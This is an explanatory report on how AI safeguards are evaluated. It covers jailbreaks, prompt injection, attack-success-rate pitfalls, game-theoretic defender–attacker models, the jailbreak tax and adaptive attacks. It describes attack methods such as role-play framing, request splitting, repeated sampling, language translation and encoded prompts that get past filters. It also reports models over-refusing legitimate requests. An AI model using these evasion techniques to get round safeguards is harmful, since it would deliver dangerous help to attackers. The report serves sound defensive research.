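# Measuring how well AI defences hold up, and modelling attackers and defenders

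## Defences, attackers and the basic ideas of game theory

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can give help that their developers want to prevent, such as help with building a weapon or breaking into someone's computer. Developers build defences against this, and other people try to get past them. It has proved hard to measure how much any given defence helps.

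Suppose a developer tries 500 attacks on its model and 200 succeed, an attack success rate of 40%. The developer adds a filter and runs the same 500 attacks again, and now five succeed, or 1%. The filter stops most of the attacks on that list, but it may not stop the people the developer worries about. They may never have used those attacks, and once they run into the filter they can look for others. Success rates can be much higher when attackers adapt to a defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tried a standard set of ready-made attacks on two published defences, and as few as 1% succeeded. When they tuned their attacks against each defence, more than 95% succeeded.

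Some researchers try to build better measurements of how well AI defences hold up. Others use game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what somebody else chooses, to work out how attackers and defenders will respond to each other.

### Kinds of defence

The most basic defence is refusal training, which changes the model itself. After a model has learned from a large body of text, the developer trains it further on examples where the right response to a harmful request is to refuse.

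A filter is a separate program, often a smaller language model, that sorts text into harmful and harmless. An input filter checks the user's prompt and an output filter checks the reply. Checking the two separately can miss harmful replies, because a reply can look harmless on its own but be dangerous as an answer to a particular prompt. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an "exchange" filter that Anthropic, the company behind Claude, used to address this. It first checks the prompt, then checks the reply in batches as the model produces it, taking the whole conversation into account. It cost about 50% more to run than the pair of filters it replaced.

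Monitors of internal activity are much cheaper. As a language model works through a text, it computes a long list of numbers, its activations, at every word or piece of a word. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results, and turns the sum into a probability that the exchange is harmful:

p = σ(w · a + b)

Here a is the list of activations, w and b are numbers learned from labelled examples, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The model has to compute the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. In the final system that Cunningham and colleagues built, a probe screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a second stage, which combines a probe with an external filter. On real traffic the system flagged 0.05% of exchanges, compared with a refusal rate of 0.38% for the company's first version. Reports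 should include figures like these with any success rate, because a filter that refused everybody would block every attack but be useless.

Other defences limit what a user or a model can do, whatever the text looks like. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, list identity checks, bans for users who appear malicious, and caps on the number of queries. For agents, meaning models that use tools such as an email account or a web browser, they suggest that designers assume some attacks will work and give different models different permissions to limit the damage a misled model can do. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* adds "maintenance" safeguards, which are meant to keep the other defences effective as new attacks appear.

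### What attackers want and what they can reach

In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who writes an input that gets the model to give help it should refuse. In a prompt injection, the user is usually the victim. A third party hides instructions in a web page, email or document, and the model reads them while working for the user. Vassilev and colleagues trace this weakness to language models receiving data and instructions through the same channel, a flaw that also underlies decades-old attacks on databases. The difference between the two attacks affects which defences can work. For example, banning accounts may stop jailbreakers, but it won't stop a prompt injection by someone who has no account.

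A claim that a defence is strong has to specify the attacker. A threat model does this by describing what the attacker wants, knows and can access, and what resources they have. The attacker might want to get forbidden help, obtain private data, make the model mislead its user, or stop the service from working. Vassilev and colleagues note that, besides sending queries, an attacker may control documents that the model will read, part of its training data, or its parameters, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour.

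Access to the model itself usually comes in three levels, which Nasr and colleagues define as follows:

- **Full access** ("white-box"). The attacker has the parameters, can observe the internal activity, and can calculate how a small change to the input would change the output.
- **Output scores.** The attacker can send any input and gets back the probabilities the model assigned to possible outputs. A failed attempt then still carries information, because the scores show whether it came close.
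- **Output text only.** The attacker sees the final reply and nothing else, which is the position of an ordinary chatbot user.

These levels are not fully separate. Anyone can download a model with public parameters, develop an attack on it with full access, and then try that attack on a closed model. Vassilev and colleagues report that some attacks work on both. Knowledge of the defence is also separate from access to the model. Nasr and colleagues tested a defence that relied on a hidden test prompt. Their automated attack beat it 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know how the defence worked, and 95% of the time when the attacker had full knowledge of it.

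Researchers and developers are most likely to misunderstand each other over how much computing power to assume an attacker has. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers a great deal of it because they wanted to know whether a defence works, not how hard it is to break. By their standard, a defence that a cluster of processors can defeat in 24 hours does not offer real security. That standard is right for a defence that has to hold against a determined state, but a developer who mainly worries about people who would spend only an evening on an attack could reasonably call the same defence a success. Neither is wrong, because they have different threat models. The AI Security Institute sensibly asks developers to write down which attackers they have in mind and what they assume about them.

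### What a failed attack shows

One successful attack proves that a defence has a weakness, but no number of failed attacks can prove that it has none, because the next one might work. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, makes this argument about security in general. Calling a system secure is a claim about the future, and a system with no known weakness might be secure or might have a weakness that no attacker has found yet.

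Anthropic, for example, paid outside testers to look for a universal jailbreak for its filters, meaning a single jailbreak that works on most harmful requests in a domain, here chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The testers sent 569,000 queries to one version of the system, and none of their jailbreaks drew answers to all the target questions in nearly as much detail as an unprotected model would give. But Cunningham and colleagues add in a footnote that expert attackers from outside the paid programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and substantial effort.

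Failed attacks are some evidence that a defence works. If 300 attacks picked at random from a large collection all fail, one can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the attacks in that collection would succeed. However, this conclusion covers only that collection, and a real attacker can use attacks outside it.

Herley also argues that if no observation can show that a system is secure, then none can refute the claim that a particular measure is *necessary* for security. Defences therefore pile up, because new attacks can always justify adding one but nothing can justify removing it. He mentions that he used a six-letter, lowercase password at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident, which does not prove the password safe but does not support the case for longer ones either. The build-up of defences is a problem for AI developers, since each extra filter uses computing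 power and may turn away honest users.

His argument still allows for claims that can be refuted, as long as they set a time limit. No evidence could refute the claim that someone will eventually break a filter, but the claim that ten skilled testers will break it within 100 hours would be false if they failed.

### Two filters and two attacks

An invented example introduces the main ideas of game theory. It has two *players*, a developer and an attacker. The developer can run only one filter on each conversation. One filter is good at catching role-play, in which the attacker presents a request as fiction, and the other is good at catching splitting, in which the attacker breaks a request into harmless-looking pieces. The attacker picks one of these two attacks and tries it once. The table gives the attack's chance of success, in percent.

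| | Attacker uses role-play | Attacker uses splitting |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer runs role-play filter** | 20 | 60 |
| **Developer runs splitting filter** | 80 | 20 |

A *payoff* is the value of an outcome to a player. Here, the attacker's payoff is the number in the table, and the developer's payoff is the negative of that number. One side's gain equals the other's loss, so this is a *zero-sum* game.

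Suppose first that both players move at once, so neither sees the other's choice. A *best response* is the strategy that gives a player the best result, given what the other player does. If the developer runs the role-play filter, the attacker's best response is splitting. The developer's best response to splitting is the splitting filter, and the attacker's best response to that is role-play. The developer's best response to role-play is the role-play filter again, so the cycle repeats. An *equilibrium* is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing alone. No pair of fixed choices here is an equilibrium, because one player would always gain by switching.

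The players can, however, choose at random with fixed probabilities, which is a *mixed strategy*. Say the developer runs the role-play filter in a share p of conversations. Then:

- role-play succeeds with chance 20p + 80(1 − p) = 80 − 60p
- splitting succeeds with chance 60p + 20(1 − p) = 20 + 40p

Both attacks succeed 44% of the time when p = 0.6. If p is smaller, the attacker does better than 44% by using role-play, and if p is larger, by using splitting, so 44% is the lowest success rate that the developer can guarantee. The same calculation for the attacker gives a mixture with role-play 40% of the time. Both filters let through 44% of attacks against that mixture. The two mixtures form an equilibrium because neither player can gain by changing strategy alone.

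In a *leader-follower* game, also called a Stackelberg game after the economist who introduced it, the developer commits first and the attacker sees the commitment before choosing. If the developer commits to a single filter, the better choice is the role-play filter, and the attacker responds with splitting and succeeds 60% of the time. If the developer instead announces the 60–40 mixture, and the attacker learns the probabilities but not which filter is running in a given conversation, the success rate is 44%, the same as when both sides move at once. Committing to a single filter is therefore 16 points worse for the developer than using the mixture, but revealing the mixture's probabilities doesn't help the attacker. Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2014) point out in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* that moving at once and committing first lead to the same solution in every two-player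 zero-sum game with finitely many choices.

It is no longer true in general once the two sides care about different things. Suppose that splitting brings out more dangerous answers, so that a successful splitting attack does the developer six units of harm and a successful role-play attack one, while the attacker is equally happy with either. If both move at once, the developer still mixes 60–40, because that mix makes the two attacks equally good for the attacker. The attacker now uses role-play 80% of the time, the share at which the developer's two filters limit harm equally well. Expected harm per 100 attacks is 0.8 × 44 + 0.2 × 44 × 6 = 88 units.

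If the developer can commit, it should announce that it will run the role-play filter in 59% of conversations, slightly less than before. Role-play then succeeds 44.6% of the time and splitting 43.6%, so the attacker uses role-play every time, and the harm falls by about half, to 44.6 units. This could not last without a binding commitment, because a developer who faced only role-play would be tempted to run the role-play filter all the time, and an attacker who expected this would go back to splitting.

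Korzhyk and colleagues explain that a leader who can commit to a mixed strategy never does worse than in an equilibrium of the simultaneous game, because the leader could always commit to its equilibrium strategy. This assumes that an attacker with two equally good options picks the one the leader prefers. But they warn that some attackers will not go to the trouble of finding out what the defence is, and that some defences are hard to observe. The simultaneous game may be the better description in those cases.

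Many researchers assume an observant attacker anyway, as a precaution. Kim, Choo and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation*, argue that a policy that holds up when part of it leaks will probably hold up in milder conditions too. That is true in the zero-sum version of the example, because the 60–40 mixture guarantees 44% whatever the attacker knows. It can fail badly in the second version, because the gain from committing depends on the attacker observing the defender's policy. An attacker who didn't know about the 59% and always used splitting would do about 262 units of harm per 100 attacks.

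The example also allows only one attempt. With two independent attempts against the 60–40 mixture, an attacker has a 69% chance of succeeding at least once, which is one reason developers use bans and query limits.

### Who moves first

Which of these games fits depends on the time scale. Over weeks or months, the developer moves first by releasing a model with its defences, and attackers can then study those defences for as long as the product is available. The title of Nasr and colleagues' paper, "The Attacker Moves Second", refers to this order.

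Within a single exchange the order is reversed, and the attacker moves first. In *MAGIC* (2026), which trains an attacking model and a defending model against each other, the attacker chooses a prompt and the defender replies after seeing it. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) uses the same order in a zero-sum game. A scoring program rates each pair of prompt and reply from −1 to 1, and the defender tries to raise the score while the attacker tries to lower it. Moving second helps the defender because it can fit its reply to the prompt, and it can always refuse. The equilibrium in *MAGIC* therefore requires the defender to have a best response to every possible prompt, including prompts the attacker is unlikely to send.

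A longer conversation mixes the two orders of play. *Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense* (Han and Zhu, 2025) models an attacker who opens with a query and a defender who accepts it, rejects it or steers the conversation elsewhere. The attacker sees that reply before writing the next prompt, so Han and Zhu treat the defender as the leader in each round. In their example, a flat refusal would have ended the conversation, but the defender turns down the request and offers a safer tip instead. The reply seems harmless at the time, yet the attacker uses it to build a follow-up question, which succeeds.

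The two time scales also constrain each other. A deployed model's reply depends on its training and filter settings, which the developer chose before release, so the model does not work out a fresh best response to each prompt. An attacker who has had months to experiment can search for a prompt that those choices handle badly, and the defender then gets little benefit from replying second. The developer can, however, move again. Anthropic built the exchange filter after its own tests of its earlier filters found two classes of attack that got past them.

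## What an attack success rate measures

When developers test a filter, or researchers publish a new jailbreak, they usually report the result as an attack success rate (ASR). To produce one, testers pick a list of harmful requests and an attack method, which typically rewrites each request or adds something to it. They choose the model's settings, including its *temperature*, which controls how random the choice of each word is. At a high temperature, the same prompt can get a very different reply each time. They also pick a judge, a person or more often a program, to decide whether each reply counts as a success. If the attack makes several attempts at each request, they need a rule for combining the results.

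An attack success rate (ASR) is normally the share of requests for which at least one attack works, rather than the share of attacks that work. Suppose an attacker sends 50 versions of each of 100 requests, and for 60 of those requests exactly one version gets a harmful answer. Most testers would report an ASR of 60%, although only 60 of the 5,000 attacks (1.2%) worked.

### The number and its estimand

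*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) argues that many published comparisons of ASRs don't support the conclusions people draw from them. It starts with a medical trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, against 40% on the standard one. Those figures describe the patients in the trial, but a doctor who calls the new treatment better is making a claim about other patients, whose chance of survival the trial can only estimate. Statisticians call the real quantity, here that chance of survival, the *estimand*, and the measured number an *estimate* of it.

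An attack success rate (ASR) of 65% describes only one set of requests, replies and verdicts. To claim that a model is safe or an attack is strong, researchers need an estimand, such as the chance that a harmful request of a certain kind, attacked under certain conditions, gets an answer that actually breaks the rules. Defining it means specifying which requests matter, what the attacker can do, and what counts as success. The definition of success has to be separate from the judge, which applies it imperfectly.

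Chouldechova and colleagues then give two conditions that together make a comparison of ASRs meaningful. First, the estimands must be comparable. Comparing three-year survival on one treatment with two-year survival on another, for example, fails this condition. Second, each ASR must be a valid measurement of its estimand. Testing more requests reduces random error but does not fix a comparison that fails either condition.

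### Several tries at each request

The rule for combining attempts is the easiest way to end up with estimands that don't match. Say each try at a request succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. One try fails with probability 1 − p, so k tries all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and

P(at least one success in k tries) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The main case that Chouldechova and colleagues examine comes from a 2023 paper by Huang and colleagues, who attacked Llama 2, an open model from Meta, by varying its settings without changing the request. They reported an ASR of 89%, against 31% for an established attack that searches for a string of characters to add to the request. But their method drew eight replies under each of 49 settings, or 392 replies per request, and a scoring program picked the most harmful-looking one for the judge. The older attack got one reply per request. An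 attack with a 1% chance of success per try has a 1 − 0.99^392, or 98%, chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries, so even a very weak attack could have scored far above 31%. The older attack might still be worse, but we can't tell from these two figures. A fairer test would have given it 392 tries too, using the strings it produced during its search.

Repeating a request unchanged is a strong attack. Chouldechova and colleagues took 160 requests from a large published comparison of 17 jailbreaks and sent each one, unaltered, 50 times to a small version of Llama 2 at a very high temperature. For 83% of the requests, their judge counted at least one reply as a success. The best jailbreak in the published comparison had scored 88% on that model with about the same number of tries, and most of the others had scored below 60%. The two judges were not identical, so the five-point gap means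 little. The published study had compared its jailbreaks with a baseline of one plain try per request, which made them look much better than they would have against 50 tries.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, saw the same effect at an ordinary temperature. When they sent 50 plain requests to a small Llama 2 model once each, none of their three judges counted any successes. When they sent each request 100 times, even the strictest judge counted a success on half of the requests. They also found that changing the number and arrangement of tries could reverse a ranking. On another small model, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request beat one that wraps it in a story by 64% to 32%. When they gave the rewriting attack one search instead of five and the story attack five replies instead of one, the story attack won by 66% to 16%.

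A many-try rate is the right measure when attackers can easily retry, while a single-try rate is more realistic when the developer bans users after one suspicious prompt. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports both rates for prompt injections against an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Across five malicious tasks, the average success rate was 57% with one attempt and 80% with 25.

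*The Great Pretender* (2026) proposes a stricter rule, which counts a request as a success only if every try works. If each try works with probability p, the chance that all k tries work is p^k, which falls as k grows. An attack that works 90% of the time is almost certain to succeed at least once in ten tries, but has only a 35% chance of succeeding in all ten. The stricter rule is useful for testing whether an attacker can rely on a jailbreak, while the usual rule, which requires only one success, is useful for testing whether any harmful answer gets out.

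### Requests that differ in difficulty

The formula also uses the same p for every request, but some requests are much easier to get answered than others. Suppose two models each comply on 1% of tries, averaged over 100 requests. The first has a 1% chance of complying on every request, so 392 tries per request break 98% of them. The second always answers one request and never answers the other 99, so its ASR stays at 1% however often the attacker tries. Using the average p in the formula gives the highest many-try rate consistent with that average, and the true rate is lower whenever p varies between requests. CAISI's figures fit this, because 25 attempts succeeded 80% of the time, whereas they would have succeeded almost every time if every task had had a 57% chance per attempt.

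Differences between requests also explain an odd result from Chouldechova and colleagues. As they raised the temperature of a larger Llama 2 model, its single-try ASR stayed at about 20% except at the highest settings, while its ASR over 49 tries climbed. Many requests became less likely to succeed on any one try, but fewer had practically no chance of success, and even a small chance per try adds up over 49 tries.

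Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, use the spread of difficulty to predict what many tries would do. They assume that the chances for different requests follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and fit it to the results of a small number of tries, n. For a larger number, N, the prediction is

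ASR(N) ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR(n)) × (n/N)^a

Here a is one of the fitted numbers, and a low value means that many requests have a close to zero chance of breaking on any one try. If 100 tries break 60% of requests and a is 0.4, then 1,000 tries should break about 84%. When they used 100 tries to predict the result of 1,000, their predictions were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. They also found an attack on GPT-4.1-mini that did worse than a rival with one try but better with 15, so a ranking from single tries may not hold for an attacker who makes many. The fitted values apply only to one combination of attack, model, judge and list of requests. The method also assumes that tries are independent, which is false if the attacker learns from failures.

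### Errors by the judge

Even when the estimands match, the judge can get the measurement wrong. Let α be the true share of requests on which an attack succeeds, with one try each. The judge's true positive rate, TPR, is the share of real successes that it counts as successes. Its false positive rate, FPR, is the share of failures that it wrongly counts. Real successes then add TPR × α to the reported figure and failures add FPR × (1 − α), so

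expected ASR = TPR·α + FPR·(1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues use this to show how two equally vulnerable systems can get different scores. In their example, attacks succeed half the time on both, and the judge is right about 80% of replies from each. The reported ASRs are nevertheless 0.46 and 0.60. Given those figures, the judge's error rates must be as follows:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
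| True success rate (α) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| True positive rate (TPR) | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| False positive rate (FPR) | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Judge's accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Expected ASR | 0.46 | 0.60 |

The judge misses more successes on system A and raises more false alarms on system B, but its overall accuracy doesn't show this difference. Something like this seems to happen in practice. Chouldechova and colleagues point to an earlier study in which a rule-based judge gave an attack a success rate of 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A judge built on ChatGPT reversed the order, with rates of 64% and 36%.

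A tester who knows both error rates for a system can undo the bias by solving for α:

α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

This gives 0.5 for both systems in the table. But it requires separate error rates for each model and each attack, which Chouldechova and colleagues say studies rarely report. The omission matters most when defences are strong. If attacks really succeed 1% of the time, a judge with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.05 will give a success rate of about 6%, mostly from false alarms. Adding a defence that stopped every remaining attack would only lower the reported rate to 5%.

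For some attacks, many of the recorded successes can be false. Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks on three small open models and scored the replies in three ways. The crudest judge counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success, and it gave the highest score, 96.0%, to translating requests into less widely used languages. A language model that checked whether replies were specific and convincing gave the same attack 2.7%, the lowest score of the eight. When Nguyen and colleagues read the final replies from one model, they found that 31 of 50 had only translated the request back into English.

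Judges built on language models can also be unreliable. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four of them with 6,642 human labels on replies to five kinds of attack, and reports accuracy only slightly better than chance on a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies. If accuracy were exactly at chance, TPR would equal FPR and the expected ASR would be the same whatever α is, so the ASR would contain no information about the model. The audit makes judges look somewhat worse than they are in general, because the human labellers saw only replies that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful. This excluded plain refusals, which are presumably easy to judge. The finding still matters a good deal, because flagged replies are the ones that make up an ASR.

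Repeated tries increase the effect of false alarms on the ASR. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, a model that never gives a harmful answer will still appear to fail on 98% of requests after 392 tries at each. One attack in the audit, which makes up to 10,000 tries per request, had the highest reported ASR in one comparison. It had the lowest after the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the share of flagged replies that were really harmful. They suggest collecting several flagged replies for each request before counting a success, because several are less likely than one to all be false alarms.

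### Requests that break no rule

Even with a perfect judge of whether a model complied, an attack success rate would be misleading if the requests were not harmful. The 160 requests in the published comparison of jailbreaks were supposed to violate the usage policies of large AI companies. Depending on the model, 31% to 52% of them succeeded with no jailbreak, and in some categories the rate was above 80%. This could mean that the models were very unsafe or that many of the requests were mild. Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests and found, for example, a question about how to use adult dating apps successfully.

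They compared each of the ten requests on political activities with OpenAI's policy. Only one would clearly have broken the policy if a model had complied. Seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. Many asked whether the model *could* do something forbidden without asking it to do it. One asked if the model could provide persuasive scripts for phoning constituents, and Llama 3 answered with a template so generic that it is hard to call persuasive. The original study had reported success rates above 80% in this category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and concluded that the models failed to enforce an explicit ban, but requests like these are weak evidence for that conclusion.

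Harmless requests on the list can also make a defence look better than it is. A filter that blocks questions about dating apps will lower the ASR on this list, even though it only turns away people with ordinary questions. Comparisons between categories have a related problem, because nobody has matched their difficulty. A model might look weaker on adult content than on hate speech only because the adult content requests were milder.

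Even real successes differ in how much they matter. CAISI's five tasks included sending a harmless email to a stranger, running a malicious program, and stealing a user's files for ransom. The average success rate of 57% gives every task the same weight. CAISI therefore recommends looking at each task separately, because a low success rate at stealing files could matter more than a high one at sending the email.

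### What a success is worth to the attacker

A jailbroken model may comply and still be of little use. In 2026, a researcher claimed to have jailbroken Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. SecurityWeek reported the company's reply that the model had not produced some of the outputs and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) found that most automated judges scored jailbreaks too highly because they gave credit when a model complied but could not give useful help.

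It is hard to grade instructions for a weapon, so Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, used questions with known answers. They trained or instructed models to refuse mathematics or biology questions, jailbroke them, and marked the answers. The *jailbreak tax* is the share of the original accuracy that the attack destroys:

tax = (accuracy without the refusals − accuracy when jailbroken) / accuracy without the refusals

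The second accuracy counts only questions that the jailbroken model answered, so the tax is separate from the success rate. Llama 3.1 70B normally got 94% of a set of school maths problems right. Under an attack in which another model rewrites the prompt, the tax was 91%, which leaves about 8% right. Some other attacks had almost no tax, and there was no clear link between an attack's tax and its success rate. The tax can change how attacks rank, because an attack that always gets an answer but has a 91% tax produces fewer correct answers than an attack with no tax that works one time in five. Larger models did no better, and the tax stayed high for most attacks even on the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama.

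Newer results, however, suggest that jailbreaks impair stronger models less. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, a study from Anthropic, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models with five sets of biology questions. The weakest model, Haiku 4.5, lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, while Opus 4.6 at maximum reasoning effort lost 7.7%. This is partly because many of the jailbreaks disguise the request in a code, which stronger models are better at decoding. The most effective attack, an automated one tuned against Anthropic's filters, reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by only 2% and got past the filters on at least 92% of a small set of harmful biology prompts.

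The two studies disagree about whether the jailbreak tax is lower for stronger models, but they used different attacks as well as different models. The largest taxes that Nikolić and colleagues measured came from attacks in which a language model rewrites the prompt. The rewriting could garble the question, and a stronger target model can't recover information that has been lost. Zhu and colleagues built their prompts from fixed templates. For each jailbreak, they also tried ten ways of asking and kept the best, as a determined attacker would. Within their set of attacks, the trend towards a lower tax for stronger models is fairly convincing.

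However, the study tested models from only one company and used harmless stand-ins for dangerous questions, and most of its 28 jailbreaks would not get past current filters. The jailbreaks reduced performance more on questions that needed a lot of reasoning than on questions of recall, with losses of 21.8% on the most demanding set and 12.0% on the least. In a preliminary test on a longer agentic task, a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training lost 40%. The jailbreak tax may therefore persist on the long, difficult projects that worry developers most. Zhu and colleagues still advise developers not to rely on it when arguing that a model is safe, which seems right because the strongest attack they tested hardly reduced performance.

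### What a defence adds and what it costs

A low ASR on a defended model could mean that the defence works, that the model would have refused anyway, or that the attacks were poor. To tell these apart, testers have to run the same attacks on the same model without the defence, with the same requests, judge and number of tries, and measure the defence's benefit as the difference between the two rates.

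Anthropic published figures of this kind for prompt injections against Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. According to VentureBeat, when the model operated a computer through its screen, attackers succeeded within 200 attempts 78.6% of the time without extra safeguards and 57.1% of the time with them. The safeguards therefore prevented about a quarter of the successes, a real but modest benefit. In a restricted coding environment, the same attack failed on all 200 attempts even without the safeguards. If Anthropic had tested only the defended system there, it would have found a perfect score that was not due to the safeguards.

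A new attack needs a different baseline, the plain request. Nguyen and colleagues recommend sending that request as many times as the attack is allowed, along with a single attempt for comparison. This shows how much of the success comes from the attack and how much from repeated attempts.

Judging a defence also requires counting the harmless requests it refuses, which an ASR leaves out. These refusals can easily outnumber the attacks. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, a filter that stops 95% of harmful requests and refuses 1% of harmless ones will refuse about 105 harmless requests for every harmful one it stops.

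Recent models show the trade-off. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that in tests of coding agents on cybersecurity tasks, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones. When Claude Fable 5 won't handle a request, it sometimes passes it to an older model, Opus 4.8. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* (2026), an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes how this affected independent tests of the model. The testing firm Artificial Analysis found that Opus 4.8 answered about 8% of the tasks in its main index, mostly science questions. Another firm, Vals AI, found that Fable 5 refused nearly every biology and cybersecurity question. It published one set of scores that included the older model's answers and another that counted each refusal as a failure. The second set is more useful to a biologist deciding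 whether to pay for the model.

Chouldechova and colleagues concede that much red teaming doesn't need an attack success rate. Many testers are only looking for examples of failure, including kinds nobody had thought of. A tester who gets an agent to send a user's files to a stranger has found something for the developer to fix, whether it took one attempt or a thousand.

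## Attackers who adapt to the defence, and proofs that cover every attacker in a set

An attack success rate describes the attacks that testers tried, but real attackers can try others. Security researchers therefore often want to know a defence's *worst-case robustness*, meaning how well it performs against the strongest attack that the threat model allows. This is the share of requests for which no allowed attack gets a harmful answer.

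The set of allowed attacks is usually far too large to try in full. Testers try some of them and count the requests that survive. Every safe request survives, but so do some unsafe ones, because the attack that would have worked was not on the testers' list. Leaving aside errors by the judge,

robustness ≤ share of requests that survive the test

Testing a defence gives only an upper limit on its robustness. If the defence holds on 95% of requests in a test, its true robustness could be 95%, 40% or zero. Stronger attacks bring the upper limit down. A lower limit requires a proof, and researchers have proofs only for some narrow sets of attacks.

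### How image defences failed

Much of what researchers know about this comes from image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into categories. Small changes to a picture can make a classifier mislabel it. In his talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini describes a classifier that recognises a cat but, after changes people can hardly see, is 99% confident that the picture shows guacamole. Researchers call pictures altered in this way *adversarial examples*. Under a typical threat model, the attacker can change each pixel value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

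The usual attack uses the gradient, a calculation of how a small change to each number would affect the classifier's error. Developers use gradients in training to adjust the classifier's parameters and reduce its error, whereas an attacker uses them to adjust the picture and increase the error.

In 2017, Carlini and David Wagner got past ten methods for detecting adversarial examples, as *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences that a leading conference had just accepted. Seven worked by spoiling the gradient, for example with random steps or abrupt jumps in the calculation. This stopped the usual attack from finding adversarial examples but did not remove them. The three researchers estimated the gradient in other ways and defeated six of the seven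 defences completely and one partly. The other two defences used adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to the training data. The better of them kept an accuracy of 47% under attack, which is only an upper limit.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) warns that attacks very often fail because testers make a correctable error in applying them. Athalye and colleagues suggest running the attack with no limit on how much it may change a picture. It should then always succeed, so if it fails, the attack is faulty. Carlini describes a defence from a top security conference whose developers had tested it with an attack that made the classifier *more* accurate. He reversed the direction of the attack by changing one character of the code, and the classifier's accuracy, which was 92% on unaltered pictures, fell to 5%.

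By 2020, nearly all new defences came with adaptive tests, up from almost none in 2017. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) still defeated all thirteen defences they examined. The defences' developers had often reused an attack adapted to an earlier defence without changing it to suit their own. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that researchers could not automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needs its own.

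In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) combined four attacks into AutoAttack, an automated test that serves as a minimum standard and has no settings for the tester to get wrong. They ran it on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases, they found lower robustness than the papers had reported. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, later used AutoAttack to score more than 120 defences, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022).

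AutoAttack made defences comparable, but its scores are still upper limits on their robustness. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) presents a tool that fits attacks to each defence. It found 3.0% to 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack on 10 of 24 defences. Better testing also showed how little the defences were improving. Carlini says the best scores levelled off in the four years after AutoAttack appeared. He also says he can tell within two days whether a new image defence works, but doesn't think anyone can do this for a language model.

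### Why language models have no standard test

*Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains how attacks on image classifiers differ from jailbreaks. An attack on a picture of a cat is interesting only if the altered picture still shows a cat, since swapping in a picture of a dog would not reveal a flaw in the classifier. Researchers therefore naturally limit the attacker to small changes, and they can all test against the same limit. A jailbreak can use any text, because instructions for a weapon are harmful whatever prompt produced them.

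Success is also harder to define. A tester can easily see whether a classifier gave the wrong label, but deciding whether a reply is harmful requires a judge, and judges make errors. Rando and colleagues point out that if a defence blocks replies using the same program that the testers use as their judge, it will score perfectly even if that program misses many harmful replies.

The search for attacks is harder too. Words can't be changed by tiny amounts the way pixels can, so gradients are only a rough guide. Researchers also have no formula for harm, so they maximise a stand-in, such as the probability that the reply starts by agreeing to help. One well-known attack of this kind needs 256,000 queries to find a string of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words). When Rando and colleagues wrote, people working by hand still found better attacks than programs did. Companies also update their models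 without announcing it, so testers often can't repeat each other's experiments.

Language models may still turn out to be easier to *defend*. Carlini grants that there are far fewer possible prompts than possible pictures, though he doubts anyone could confirm that a defence had succeeded. Another argument is that a language model only has to avoid certain content, whereas a classifier has to label every picture correctly. Rando and colleagues reply that the same dangerous knowledge can be expressed in many forms, including answers to a series of questions that each look harmless.

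They accept that newer models are generally harder to jailbreak, but see this as progress against the average attack, not the worst one. For scientific purposes, they recommend studying narrower problems with clear rules, such as jailbreaks that may only add a prefix of fixed length. Such rules would make defences comparable, as they did for images, but a developer can't make real attackers follow them.

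### Twelve defences under stronger attack

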